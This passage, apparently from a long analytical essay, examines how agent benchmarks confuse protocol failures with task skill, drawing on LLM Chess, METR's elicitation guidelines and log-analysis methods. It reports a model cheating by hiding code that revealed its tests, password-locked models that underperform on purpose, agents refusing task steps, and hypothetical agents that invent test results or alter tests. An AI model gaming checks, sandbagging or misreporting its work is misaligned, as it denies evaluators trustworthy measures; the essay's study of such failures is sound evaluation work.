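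The same calculation applies when evaluators discard episodes for reasons unrelated to the protocol. In their analysis of timeouts, Buchanan and colleagues excluded about 27% of episodes because of infrastructure faults, such as crashed environments and interruptions by the model's provider. If an agent passed 60% of the remaining episodes, its pass rate over all of them could be anywhere from 44% to 71%. The true uncertainty is probably much smaller, since many such faults have little to do with the agent, although a long episode has more time to encounter one. Ding and colleagues also exclude these episodes, but they reject a model's results if more than 10% of its episodes end this way, which limits the range to 10 percentage points.

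Evaluators can avoid conditional averages by grading what the agent achieved in every episode. *FDE-Bench* does this, and so does VIGIL, which scores reaching the goal (*W*) separately from getting credit for it (*B*). This works when the agent leaves behind files or a changed scene that the evaluator can check, but a Taboo game that the Game Master aborts before the first guess leaves nothing to grade.

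## Experiments that try to separate instruction following from task skill

A benchmark can report a played rate and a quality score separately even if both depend on the same ability. To show that instruction following and task skill are separate, researchers would have to change each without changing the other. In the user-count task, one change would make an agent write valid JSON and a correct "ANSWER:" line more often without improving its counts, and another would improve its counts without affecting how often it obeys the protocol.

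Both results together could still have a simpler explanation. Suppose a model has a single general ability, rated from 0 to 10, and needs a 3 to obey the protocol and a 7 to solve the task. Raising its rating from 2 to 4 would improve only its compliance, and raising it from 4 to 8 would improve only its task score. But under this explanation, no model could solve the task and still break the protocol. Researchers can rule it out if they find one model that solves tasks but often breaks the protocol and another that obeys the protocol but can't solve the tasks. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation.

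### Chess with three permitted actions

Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, looked at both abilities in the same games. A model plays black against a program that chooses its legal moves at random. For every move, the model gets a fresh conversation with no record of earlier moves and can take three actions:

- `get_current_board` shows the position.
- `get_legal_moves` lists the permitted moves.
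- `make_move`, followed by a move such as "e7e5", ends the turn.

The model has up to ten exchanges to make its move and three attempts in each exchange to give a valid action. If it exceeds either limit, it loses the game. A game that reaches 100 moves per side is a draw. The score is the share of games won plus half the share drawn, so a model that draws every game gets 50%.

The table shows how the games ended, in percent. Each model played 30 games.

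| Model | Lost through protocol failure | Lost by checkmate | Drawn | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 reasoning models | 24.4 | 0.0 | 30.2 | 45.4 |
| Average of 29 other models | 71.9 | 2.8 | 24.6 | 0.7 |
| o3 (medium effort) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0.0 | 3.3 | 96.7 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 23.3 |

The averages leave out 35 models that scored zero because they lost every game through protocol failures, so these failures were more common than the table suggests.

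Qwen2.5-Max followed the protocol more reliably than DeepSeek-R1 but won fewer games. It never lost a game through a protocol failure, but it also never beat an opponent that moved at random. DeepSeek-R1 lost 18 of its 30 games through protocol failures and won 7 of the other 12. A single ability can't explain both results, even if following the protocol and winning require different levels of it, because the model with more of that ability would do at least as well at both.

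The protocol measure still depends partly on chess skill. About 62% of the models' mistakes were replies in which the harness could not find an action, and the other 38% were readable but illegal moves. Models sometimes chose an illegal move even after receiving the list of legal ones, which could reflect errors in using the list or a poor grasp of the position.

### A simpler chess protocol

Kolasani and colleagues also varied the setup for two reasoning models running at low effort, which limits how much reasoning they do before answering. Some versions supplied the board or the legal moves in the prompt and removed the action for requesting that information. Another version kept all three actions but showed the board in FEN, a one-line notation that also records details such as castling rights. The table gives percentage scores over 30 games.

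| Setup | o4-mini (low) | Grok 3 Mini (low) |
|---|---|---|
| Three actions | 73.3 | 61.7 |
| Board in the prompt | 83.3 | 66.7 |
| Legal moves in the prompt | 93.3 | 68.3 |
| Both in the prompt, only `make_move` offered | 96.7 | 71.7 |
| Three actions, board in FEN | 95.0 | 63.3 |

The simpler setup must have raised o4-mini from 73.3% to 96.7% mainly by turning draws into wins, because o4-mini had no protocol failures to remove. In a larger set of 74 games with all three actions, it never lost through a protocol failure, and neither did Grok in 52 games.

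The simpler prompt probably helped in part because it always contains the board and the legal moves, whereas a model with three actions can move without first looking at the board. Changing only the notation helped o4-mini almost as much as removing two actions did. Grok's 10-point gain over 30 games is small enough to be chance.

This experiment doesn't isolate instruction following, because it changed the protocol and the available information together. A cleaner version would put the board and legal moves in every prompt but still require the model to call all three actions. If the score then fell, the extra calls would be the cause, which would mean a protocol can make a model play worse even when the model follows it.

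### Pairing a strong player with a more obedient model

Another experiment combined models that had different weaknesses. At each step, DeepSeek-R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1 mini each proposed a reply, and a fourth model, the synthesizer, read the proposals and wrote the message sent to the harness. A second team used Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of DeepSeek-R1. The table compares each team with its individual members, whose figures come from the paper's larger set of games.

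| Player | Score | Games without a protocol failure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.3% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.0% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.4% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.8% | 98.8% |
| Team with DeepSeek-R1 | 62.9% | 100% |
| Team with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 100% |

Both teams scored higher than any of their members. The helpers could hardly have supplied the chess skill, since the published figures imply that GPT-4.1 mini won none of its 84 games and GPT-4.1 won one of 80. Nor could DeepSeek-R1 have supplied the teams' perfect compliance with the instructions. This is good evidence that a system can use one model to choose moves and another to follow instructions.

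However, much of the DeepSeek team's gain may have come from draws. If it lost no games by checkmate, a score of 62.9% means it won about 26% and drew the rest. DeepSeek-R1 alone won 23% of all its games. The helpers may therefore have mostly prolonged games that DeepSeek-R1 would have forfeited, without winning many of them. The team with Gemini did win more often, since it must have won at least 58% of its games, compared with 36% for Gemini alone.

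DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 77% in the games it completed (32.3 divided by 41.9), higher than the team's 62.9%. Selection could explain the difference, because quick wins, like quick solutions in Wordle, are less likely to be aborted. If the team played as well as DeepSeek-R1 would have with perfect compliance, DeepSeek-R1 would have averaged about 53% in the aborted games, little better than a draw.

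Another possible explanation is dilution, since two of the three proposals came from a weak player and the synthesizer may sometimes have preferred them. The 77% also rests on only 13 games, so chance could account for part of the gap. Researchers could separate these explanations by having the helper rewrite DeepSeek-R1's chosen move in the right format without proposing or choosing moves.

The paper describes this experiment inconsistently in three places:

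- **Synthesizer:** The text names GPT-4.1 mini, but the caption of the results table names GPT-4.1. Alone, GPT-4.1 mini lost 30% of its games through protocol failures, mostly by using up its ten exchanges, so GPT-4.1 would explain the perfect compliance more easily.
- **Game duration:** The caption defines this measure as the share of games that finished without interruption and gives 62.4% for DeepSeek-R1, but the larger table implies 41.9%. The project's *LLM Chess Leaderboard* defines it as the average share of the maximum game length, which could explain the higher number. A value of 100% means no interruptions under both definitions.
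- **Gemini's own score:** The comparison with the team gives 41.9%, while the larger table gives 53.0% over 33 games. The team's gain is 37 points with the first figure and 26 with the second.

The choice of synthesizer matters too. When Kolasani and colleagues tried o4-mini at low effort as the synthesizer, it commented on the quality of the proposals instead of giving a valid action. Its general-purpose prompt asked for a "refined, accurate, and comprehensive reply", which may have encouraged this.

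The strongest models have since become much better at chess. The best model in the paper, o3 at low effort, had an estimated Elo rating of 758 on the Chess.com scale, where the average player has about 611. According to Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, GPT-5.5 took the lead on May 27, 2026, with a rating of 1532, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1511. According to the leaderboard's text, the reasoning models of 2025 mastered both the protocol and the chess. If the leading models now rarely break the protocol, the differences between their ratings mostly reflect chess skill, and the benchmark can no longer test whether protocol following and chess skill are separate abilities in these models.

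### Training a model in stages

Researchers can change one model through training instead of comparing models that differ in many ways. Huq and Madhyastha trained Qwen3.5-2B on successful dialogue games, first on complete games and then on single turns. In the second stage, each example paired the conversation so far with the next message, which the model had to produce. The 20,202 successful games yielded about 106,000 such examples. Short, clean messages counted slightly more in training.

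| Version | Played rate | Conditional quality | Clemscore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.6% | 41.7 | 11.9 |
| After complete games | 85.6% | 53.5 | 45.8 |
| After single turns | 83.8% | 63.7 | 53.3 |
| Final version | 83.3% | 68.6 | 57.1 |

The first stage raised both the played rate and quality, so it changed more than compliance. Successful games contain good moves as well as valid ones, and the model could have learned both.

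The second stage gave a cleaner result. Quality rose by 10 points while the played rate fell by about 2, which is close to improving skill while holding compliance constant. But the ranges that allow for aborted games overlap, and Huq and Madhyastha trained each version only once, so another run might divide the gains differently between skill and compliance.

The final version started again from the model that had learned from complete games. It trained on 30,000 of the single-turn examples and 1,100 examples prepared with a larger model's help. Of the 1,100, 100 showed an invalid message, such as a move with an added explanation, and asked for a corrected one. The played rate did not rise, but 100 examples out of 31,100 are too few to test whether such repairs work. A version with much heavier repair training had a higher clemscore than the second stage, but its score on separate non-interactive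 tests fell from 41.6 to 38.7. Intensive practice at these games may have weakened other abilities.

Most of what the model learned also seems specific to the games it trained on. In the official evaluation, the final version's clemscore rose by 32.9 points on new material from the training domain but by only 6.5 points outside it. If training had mainly improved general protocol following, the gain outside the domain should have been larger.

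### Asking a model for the wrong answer

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, kept the task the same and changed the instruction. They asked five Qwen3.5 models to answer questions normally, then to give a wrong option, the opposite of a text's sentiment, or twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. They took the questions each model had answered correctly under the normal instruction and defined the failure rate as the share for which it gave the same answer under the new one.

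The table shows results for short informal texts and for reading questions from a school exam, averaged over three wordings of each instruction.

| Model size (parameters) | Sentiment: accuracy | Sentiment: ignored new instruction | Reading: accuracy | Reading: ignored new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 88.1% | 95.7% | 70.2% | 95.7% |
| 2 billion | 89.8% | 89.8% | 81.1% | 98.0% |
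| 4 billion | 90.0% | 29.5% | 90.6% | 80.7% |
| 9 billion | 89.3% | 20.0% | 92.8% | 25.1% |
| 27 billion | 90.2% | 2.7% | 95.0% | 4.2% |

On the sentiment task, accuracy barely changed with model size, while the failure rate fell from 96% to 3%. An evaluator who measured only accuracy would have rated the smallest and largest models about equal. Compliance changed while task skill stayed almost constant, which did not happen in the dialogue-game training.

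The small models might have understood the new instruction but been unable to carry it out. Farajidizaji and Raina switched off the models' reasoning mode and, for the sentiment and multiple-choice tasks, read the answer from the probabilities of the first token. The models therefore had to find the right answer and reverse it without writing anything down. A small model might manage this if it could first write "The text is positive, so I should answer negative", but the tests did not include that condition.

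The measure is also less clear for arithmetic. A model that tries to double the answer but gets it wrong does not count as ignoring the instruction, so a low failure rate doesn't mean the doubled answers are correct. On one arithmetic set, the 27-billion-parameter model ignored the instruction in 17.7% of cases and the 9-billion-parameter model in only 5.2%, even though the larger model was better at solving the problems.

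The wording of the instructions made a large difference for some models. On financial news, the failure rate of the 9-billion-parameter model averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. It is hard to treat compliance as a fixed ability of the model when it depends this much on phrasing. The instructions were also unusual because following them meant doing the opposite of what the model had learned. Most protocols only require a particular format, so these failure rates do not predict how often agents would break a protocol.

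### Written instructions for coding agents

*A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) studied instructions closer to those that agents receive at work. It used packages of written guidance that the industry calls "skills", a different sense of the word from a model's task skill. A package might tell an agent which library to use or how to name its files. The researchers generated about 1,000 tasks from 500 packages and ran 19 combinations of model and harness on them, with and without the guidance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave every attempt two scores, one for reaching the goal and one for following the guidance.

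| Model | Goal, without guidance | Goal, with guidance | Guidance followed, without it | Guidance followed, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 59.8 | 88.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 90.3 | 97.2 | 51.2 | 85.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 89.3 | 92.0 | 48.7 | 60.1 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 84.8 | 89.2 | 40.1 | 59.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 66.0 | 66.0 | 30.4 | 46.8 |

Without guidance, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 reached their goals about equally well. With guidance, GLM's score for following it rose by 34 points and Kimi's by only 11. The prompt told the agents that the guidance was available, so Kimi's low score was not simply due to not knowing about it. Two models with similar task scores can evidently differ widely in how much written instructions change their behavior.

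The two scores overlap. Opus earned 59.8 points for following guidance it had never seen, presumably because it would have used many of the recommended practices anyway. In one task, the agent had to repair a script broken by an outdated command. Using the new command counted as following the guidance, but the script also wouldn't have worked without it. The "instruction following" score therefore partly measures knowledge of how to do the task.

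Most models scored near the top for reaching the goal, and Shaposhnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their generated tasks were probably too easy to reveal differences in task skill among the strongest models. They also used a single judge, which was one of the models tested, and they work for Tessl, whose registry listed the packages. These problems cast more doubt on the exact scores than on the large difference between GLM and Kimi. The two abilities can differ in some models but still tend to be weak together, as in the Nemotron models, which scored low on both measures.

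### Separate factors and separate representations

If instruction following were a distinct ability, it might appear as a pattern across many benchmarks. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, looked for such patterns in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They used factor analysis, a method that explains many scores through a few hidden quantities called factors. In their model, the score of model *i* on task *j* is

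score(*i*, *j*) = Σ *θ*(*i*, *c*) × *λ*(*j*, *c*) + error

where *θ* is the model's level on factor *c*, *λ* is how strongly the task depends on that factor (its loading), and the sum runs over all factors. Eight factors were enough to describe the scores. Maimon and colleagues used language models to name the factors, and one was labeled as instruction following and generation.

That label is weak evidence for a separate ability. The factor's strongest positive loading was only 0.33, which corresponds to about 11% of the variation in that task's scores. The strongest loading on the factor for general language understanding was 0.86, or about 74%. TruthfulQA, the task associated with the instruction-following factor, mainly tests whether a model avoids repeating falsehoods, and a model could do that well and still ignore a required format.

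The method also assumes that the factors are uncorrelated, so it can't show that instruction following is independent of the other abilities. A version that allowed correlated factors could estimate how closely they are related, but it might still miss protocol failures in these data because Maimon and colleagues chose prompts that produced valid outputs across models. That choice was sensible for comparing skill, but it removed much of the variation needed to study protocol failures.

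Researchers can also look inside a model for a separation between instruction following and task skill. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) gave small OLMo-2 models an instruction followed by a query. For example, the instruction was to say whether an animal can fly, and the query was the name of an animal. They saved the model's internal values at the last token of the instruction, then ran the query with a filler token in place of the instruction and inserted the saved values at that token. The right answer moved up in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, so the saved values contained information about the instruction before the model had read the query.

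When the researchers inserted values from two layers together, the effect was larger than the sum of the effects from each layer alone. They also found that the representation of the instruction influences which later parts of the network process the query. A model can therefore represent an instruction separately and still use it to decide how to solve the task. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the instructions were one or two sentences long, so the experiment does not show how an agent keeps to a protocol over many turns.

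Bigoulaeva and colleagues also scored the type of answer separately from its correctness. If a model answers "yes" when asked whether a penguin can fly, the answer is wrong but of a valid type. This distinction would also help in agent evaluations, because it credits a model for giving the kind of answer the instruction calls for even when it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly.

### When a test hides an ability

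Psychologists faced a similar problem long before language models. A young child who can reason may still fail a reasoning test because the question is hard to understand. Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it under limits such as distraction and poor memory. A low score measures performance, so researchers need further evidence to conclude that competence is missing.

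*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) applies this idea to language models. An auxiliary demand is anything a test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a grammar test that asks a model which of two sentences is acceptable demands more than one that compares the probabilities the model gives them, because the model must also understand the question. Similarly, producing an answer demands more than choosing between given answers.

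Hu and Frank compared more and less demanding tests of grammar, word prediction and two kinds of reasoning. Models scored lower on the more demanding versions, and the gap was larger for models with fewer parameters or less training. A strict protocol could have the same effect on an agent, which would make small models look worse at a task than they are. The small Qwen models that could not reverse their answers may be an example, if they understood the instruction but could not carry out two steps at once.

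One objection is that an easier test may measure a lesser ability. A model that picks the right answer from four options may have recognized it without being able to work it out, and a model that guesses will be right a quarter of the time. The gap between the two tests could therefore come from a limit on the model's skill rather than a flaw in the harder test.

Critics can also object that the distinction makes claims of competence impossible to disprove, since a defender can blame any failure on the test. Researchers can answer this objection by stating in advance which demand of the test they will remove and which models they expect to improve without it. They should also include a model that is known to lack the ability. If its score rises too, the easier test probably gives away part of the answer.

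Deciding which demands are auxiliary is also difficult. LLM Chess lets models request a list of legal moves, and so treats knowing the rules as separate from playing well. When Kolasani and colleagues removed the list and showed the board in FEN, Grok's score fell from 63.3% to 36.7%, and o4-mini's from 95.0% to 86.7%. Grok's lower score understates its ability if the benchmark is meant to measure strategy, but is the better measure if the benchmark is meant to measure chess as people play it, because a chess player has to know which moves are legal.

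### Why the separation is incomplete

In LLM Chess, reasoning models played better chess and broke the protocol far less often than other models. The two groups also differ in age, size and training, so this comparison can't show that reasoning caused both improvements. Changing one model's reasoning effort is a better test. At low effort, o3-mini lost 28.6% of its games through protocol failures and scored 37.5%. At medium effort, those figures were 2.3% and 67.0%. The additional reasoning apparently improved both abilities.

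Higher effort can also improve task skill without improving instruction following. As o4-mini went from low to high effort, its score rose from 70.9% to 96.1%, and it lost no games through protocol failures at any level. But its compliance was already perfect at low effort, so a single ability underlying both could produce the same result.

Instruction following and task skill may also compete for the same limited capacity. During early trials of LLM Chess, Kolasani and colleagues found that adding the game's history to the prompt made some models worse at following instructions. In the final setup, however, adding the history cut o4-mini's rate of serious errors from 11.2% of moves to 1.6%. Information that improves task performance can thus make the protocol harder to follow for a model that handles long prompts badly.

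Stronger reasoning does not guarantee better compliance. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, still lost most of its games through protocol failures. Farajidizaji and Raina also cite MathIF, a test in which models better at mathematical reasoning did not necessarily follow the user's constraints better. A shared resource can explain why the abilities often improve together, but other factors, such as what a developer rewards in training, could still make one improve more than the other.

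The final message is the hardest part of the protocol to separate from task skill. Writing "ANSWER:" before a number takes little knowledge of Linux, but deciding when to write it requires the agent to judge whether its count is right. In VIGIL, telling agents about obstacles reduced one model's missing reports, even though the reporting instructions stayed the same. LLM Chess avoids this difficulty because the rules of chess determine when a game is over. Its results therefore show that models can differ separately in how well they format moves and how well they choose them, but the benchmark does not test whether an agent can recognize that its work is finished.

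## What protocol failures mean for claims about capability

A model can choose good chess moves and still lose most of its games by breaking the protocol, as DeepSeek-R1 did. Such losses count toward a performance claim, such as "This model in this harness succeeds 30% of the time", but they do not by themselves establish an incapability claim, such as "This model cannot do the task".

A protocol failure counts fully against an agent's performance. In the user-count task, the agent that left out the backslashes gave no answer, and anyone who ran it in the same harness would also have got none. But its log contains a command that would have printed 12, so its score of zero is very weak evidence that the model cannot count accounts.

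A score of zero is evidence that a model lacks a skill only if a model without the skill is more likely to score zero than a model with it. Suppose a model without the skill always scores zero, while a model with the skill fails 40% of its episodes because of protocol errors and solves the rest. The unskilled model is then 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as likely to score zero on one episode. If protocol failures are independent, it is about 9,500 times as likely to score ten zeros in a row. But if the skilled model makes the same quoting error every time it tries this task, ten zeros are no better evidence than one, so repeating the test can't rule out a systematic protocol failure.

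### When a safety decision depends on a low score

Under METR's example protocol for testing dangerous autonomous abilities, a developer might release a model, use it internally or build a stronger version only if the model's score stays below a threshold after an adjustment for likely improvements. A low score caused by bad formatting gives little assurance that the model is safe, because someone who steals it could train it to use the right format.

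The protocol sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, and each further level covers tasks four times as long. If *L* is the sum of the average success rates at all levels, the agent's score in hours is

*H* = 4ᴸ / 60

In one of METR's examples, an agent succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels and on none above them, so *L* is 3.34 and *H* is 1.7 hours. If protocol failures eliminated a fifth of its successes at every level, *L* would fall to 2.67 and *H* to 41 minutes. Protocol failures alone would then put the agent below one hour, the score under which METR thought that keeping, releasing or moderately scaling up the model was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe.

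METR advises evaluators who need to be confident that a score is below a threshold to repeat the runs until the whole confidence interval lies below it. This reduces the effect of chance, but if a format error recurs in every run, more runs would only make the evaluator more confident in a score that is too low.

### Which failures METR excuses

In 2024 METR published guidelines for elicitation, meaning work on prompts, tools, the harness or training to bring out what a model can do. The guidelines are meant to help evaluators estimate what a moderate amount of this work would reveal without doing all of it. Evaluators first give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools. They then study its failures on a development set of practice tasks before running it on a separate test set. The guidelines divide failures into three types.

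| Type | Criterion | Examples | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Unrelated to underlying ability, and a small fix works on nearly all tasks | Breaking a simple format, waiting for approval, refusing, submitting unchecked work with budget to spare | Excuse it |
| Tradeoff | Easy to fix on one kind of task, but the fix may do harm on others | Checking every step until the tokens run out, guessing instead of looking something up | Excuse it, or try to fix it on the development set and count what remains |
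| Real | No obvious fix | Misunderstanding a technical concept, forgetting the goal, lacking a fact specific to the task | Try to fix it on the development set and count what remains |

The four runs of the user-count task that scored zero include all three types. The run with the missing backslashes was a spurious failure. The agent that kept checking its count until it reached the limit made a tradeoff, and so did the agent that guessed 5 without looking. The run in which the agent did not know about "nobody" was a real failure.

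Other cases are harder to classify. An agent that switches on a lamp and never reports it may have broken a simple rule about ending the episode, which would be a spurious failure, or lost track of its goal, which METR lists as a real one. The guidelines include some tests for spurious behavior: it should recur, usually go wrong in the same direction, and be something an attentive person without special knowledge could spot and correct. InternVL's missing reports in VIGIL seem to meet these tests, although its behavior hardly changed when the researchers removed two discouraging lines from the prompt.

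Evaluators can excuse a protocol failure by fixing the cause and rerunning the task, by correcting the mistake and letting the agent continue, or by counting the run as a success. The last is the most generous, because an agent that gets past a format error may still fail the task.

To guard against misuse, METR asks evaluators to explain every failed run so that an outsider can check the explanation against the log. It also lists warning signs:

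- Scores on one task vary wildly, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10.
- The agent often fails easy tasks, which suggests poor elicitation.
- The total score falls after evaluators exclude or rerun episodes, which suggests that they are gaming the result.
- The agent does much better on the development set than on the test set, which suggests that the fixes suit only the practice tasks.

Evaluators should also state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's results dramatically. Because deliberate underperformance can look like a protocol failure, METR suggests testing the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which underperforms unless its prompt contains a password.

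When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way. It also had not tested whether the types of failure are natural groups that respond to fixes as expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

Misclassifying failures can bias a capability estimate in either direction. METR's *Resources* page warns that evaluators will underestimate a model if they overlook failures that are easy to fix, and overestimate it if they excuse real ones. In a safety decision, an underestimate can lead developers to release a dangerous model, while an overestimate can lead them to take burdensome and unnecessary precautions.

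### From o1 to GPT-5.6

METR tested early versions of OpenAI's o1 models in 2024. A little work on the scaffold raised their scores substantially, but many failures that looked fixable remained when its access ended. METR therefore could not set a confident upper limit on the models' abilities.

METR classified roughly 70% of the failures it observed as spurious. One of its researchers later estimated, from work with earlier models, that a little effort could fix only about half of the issues labeled spurious. If both figures applied to the same failures, about 35% of all failures would be easy to fix, and evaluators would excuse another 35% that were not easy to fix.

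According to OpenAI's system card for o1, which describes the model's safety tests, o1 got better at following formats and instructions between a near-final version and its release. The base model stayed the same, so these gains came from small amounts of later training. OpenAI judged that its earlier test results still applied. That judgment is reasonable for tests the near-final version failed for lack of skill, but weaker for any it failed because of formatting errors.

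By November 2025, METR had measured some of these effects. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds half the time) of 2 hours 42 minutes. Reviewers then read failed runs and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent did not have. Removing those tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes.

METR calls this check "highly biased" because the reviewers looked only at failures, where they could find reasons to raise the estimate but not to lower it. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same 28%, so the faulty tasks affected the absolute figures more than the comparison between the models.

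The choice of harness mattered more. METR estimated a horizon of less than an hour for the same model in OpenAI's own Codex harness, though on a somewhat different set of tasks. An evaluator who used only that harness would have reported less than half the horizon that METR found with a different one.

Cheating is also a failure to follow instructions, but it raises the score instead of lowering it. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same kind of harness. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. The table shows how the treatment of such runs changed the estimates.

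| Model | Treatment | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Cheating counts as failure | 2.7 hours |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Cheating counts as failure, seven faulty tasks excluded | 3.5 hours |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Cheating counts as success | 3.8 hours |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Cheating counts as success, seven faulty tasks excluded | 5.3 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours |
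| GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs with cheating excluded | 71 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating counts as success | over 270 hours |

A run in which the agent cheated doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a failure may underestimate the model, and counting it as a success may overestimate it. Excluding such runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which left an estimate with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measure of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

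METR has also changed when it makes corrections. In the 2026 procedure, described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators choose a harness and fix spurious failures on the development set, then run each test task six times. They rerun episodes when the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair, check whether the agent had enough tokens, and review possible cheating. The 2024 guidelines required evaluators to excuse other spurious failures in test runs. The 2026 description includes no such step. This leaves less room for biased judgments after evaluators see the results, but a protocol failure that first appears in the test probably stays in the score.

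### Finding the cause in the logs

An evaluator has to know why an episode failed before deciding whether to excuse the failure. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this requires systematic log analysis, though they don't claim that log analysis is enough to make an evaluation trustworthy. They cite Transluce, which raised a model's performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages.

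Kirgis and colleagues give the example of τ-Bench Airline, where excluding the 25 faulty tasks nearly doubled the average score. They conclude that the original benchmark had under-elicited the agents' abilities by nearly 50%. The faults were in the tasks and their grading, so this is an example of spurious failures in general, not protocol failures. It also doesn't show that the agents could do the 25 excluded tasks. To find that out, the researchers would have had to repair the tasks and run them again.

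The score was pass^5, the chance of success in all of five attempts. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, its score for the task is

C(*c*, 5) / C(*n*, 5)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* runs out of *a*. With five runs, a single failure reduces the score for that task to zero. An agent that always solves the problem but breaks the protocol in 5% of runs would score only about 77% on average (0.95⁵), so this measure magnifies even rare protocol failures.

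Claude Sonnet 4.5, like GPT-5, blamed the benchmark too often when it searched for faulty tasks. Kirgis and colleagues told both models to blame the benchmark only if the agent had obeyed the policy and reasonably followed the customer's request. Claude still flagged 9 of the 25 tasks that human reviewers considered sound, and 24 of the 25 they considered faulty.

In 13 of the tasks that remained after the researchers removed the faulty ones, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were roughly equal. An airline should count these failures in full, whatever it concludes from the scores about the models' abilities.

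*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for analyzing logs and illustrates it with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks on which a model had scored unexpectedly low.

1. Define the purpose. They wanted to know whether the evaluation had worked as intended.
2. Build a database of logs. They removed empty and incomplete runs, a step that could also delete the evidence if the question were about missing final messages.
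3. Explore the logs. Some agents had declined to perform important steps, but a search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals.
4. Refine the question. They asked whether refusals had caused the failures.
5. Develop a scanner, a program that finds a pattern in logs. Theirs was a language model that sorted each log into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.
6. Validate the scanner. On 400 logs, 99.0% of its labels matched those of a human researcher.
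7. Use the results. An evaluator could rerun the episodes with refusals or check whether some tasks provoke more of them.

After the validation, Dubois and colleagues widened one category to include agents that abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable. They rechecked the new version against the same validation set, so agreement there is weaker evidence than agreement on fresh logs would be. The wider category could also include real capability failures, since an agent may call a task unsolvable because it doesn't know how to solve it. The agents that gave up in UK AISI's cybersecurity transcripts pose the same problem.

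### One hundred episodes

In an invented evaluation, a model repairs small programs in 100 episodes. It must call a submit tool when it finishes, and the harness grades only submitted repairs. The harness ends an episode at the first message that is unreadable or lacks a tool call, or at the message limit.

The evaluator then goes back to the 30 episodes that ended without a submission. Agents whose messages were unreadable receive the parser's error message and get two more attempts. Agents that stopped calling tools get a prompt to continue. For agents that reached the limit, the harness submits the files as they stand.

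| Original outcome | Episodes | Success after correction | Faulty repair after a full attempt | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working repair submitted | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Unreadable message | 12 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| No submission before the limit | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Message without a tool call | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Faulty repair submitted | 22 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Faulty repair submitted with invented test results | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
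| Total | 100 | 59 | 27 | 14 |

The evaluator should report three numbers:

- Raw success: 42%
- Success with protocol failures repaired: 59%
- Share still unexplained: 14%

The last figure includes the six invented test results because those agents may have skipped work they could have done.

The model's raw score with the original harness is 42%. If a safety rule requires that the model solve fewer than half of such tasks, only the raw score meets it. If the rule requires less than 70%, the repaired score also meets it, but the model could reach 73% if it could solve all the unexplained cases. With only 100 episodes, chance adds about 10 points of uncertainty in either direction.

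The result also depends on which failures the evaluator excuses. Counting all 30 episodes without a submission as successes would give 72%, 13 points above the 59% that the corrected runs support. Suppose that 5 of the 22 agents with faulty repairs had submitted them without testing, and that all 5 would succeed if sent back to work. The 59% doesn't count them as successes because they obeyed the protocol, but their failures would be spurious under METR's guidelines, which would raise the score to 64%. The evaluator should also examine the 42 original successes. If three of those agents had altered the tests, the raw and corrected scores would each fall by three points.

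### What each remedy leaves unmeasured

The next table shows the gains from applying seven remedies to the same evaluation, one at a time. The gains overlap because a clearer prompt may prevent an error that a retry would have corrected.

| Remedy used alone | Score | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer prompt | 48% | How well the model would do with other wording |
| Retries after unreadable messages | 49% | How often the first attempt fails |
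| Prompt to continue | 46% | Whether the agent can keep going unaided |
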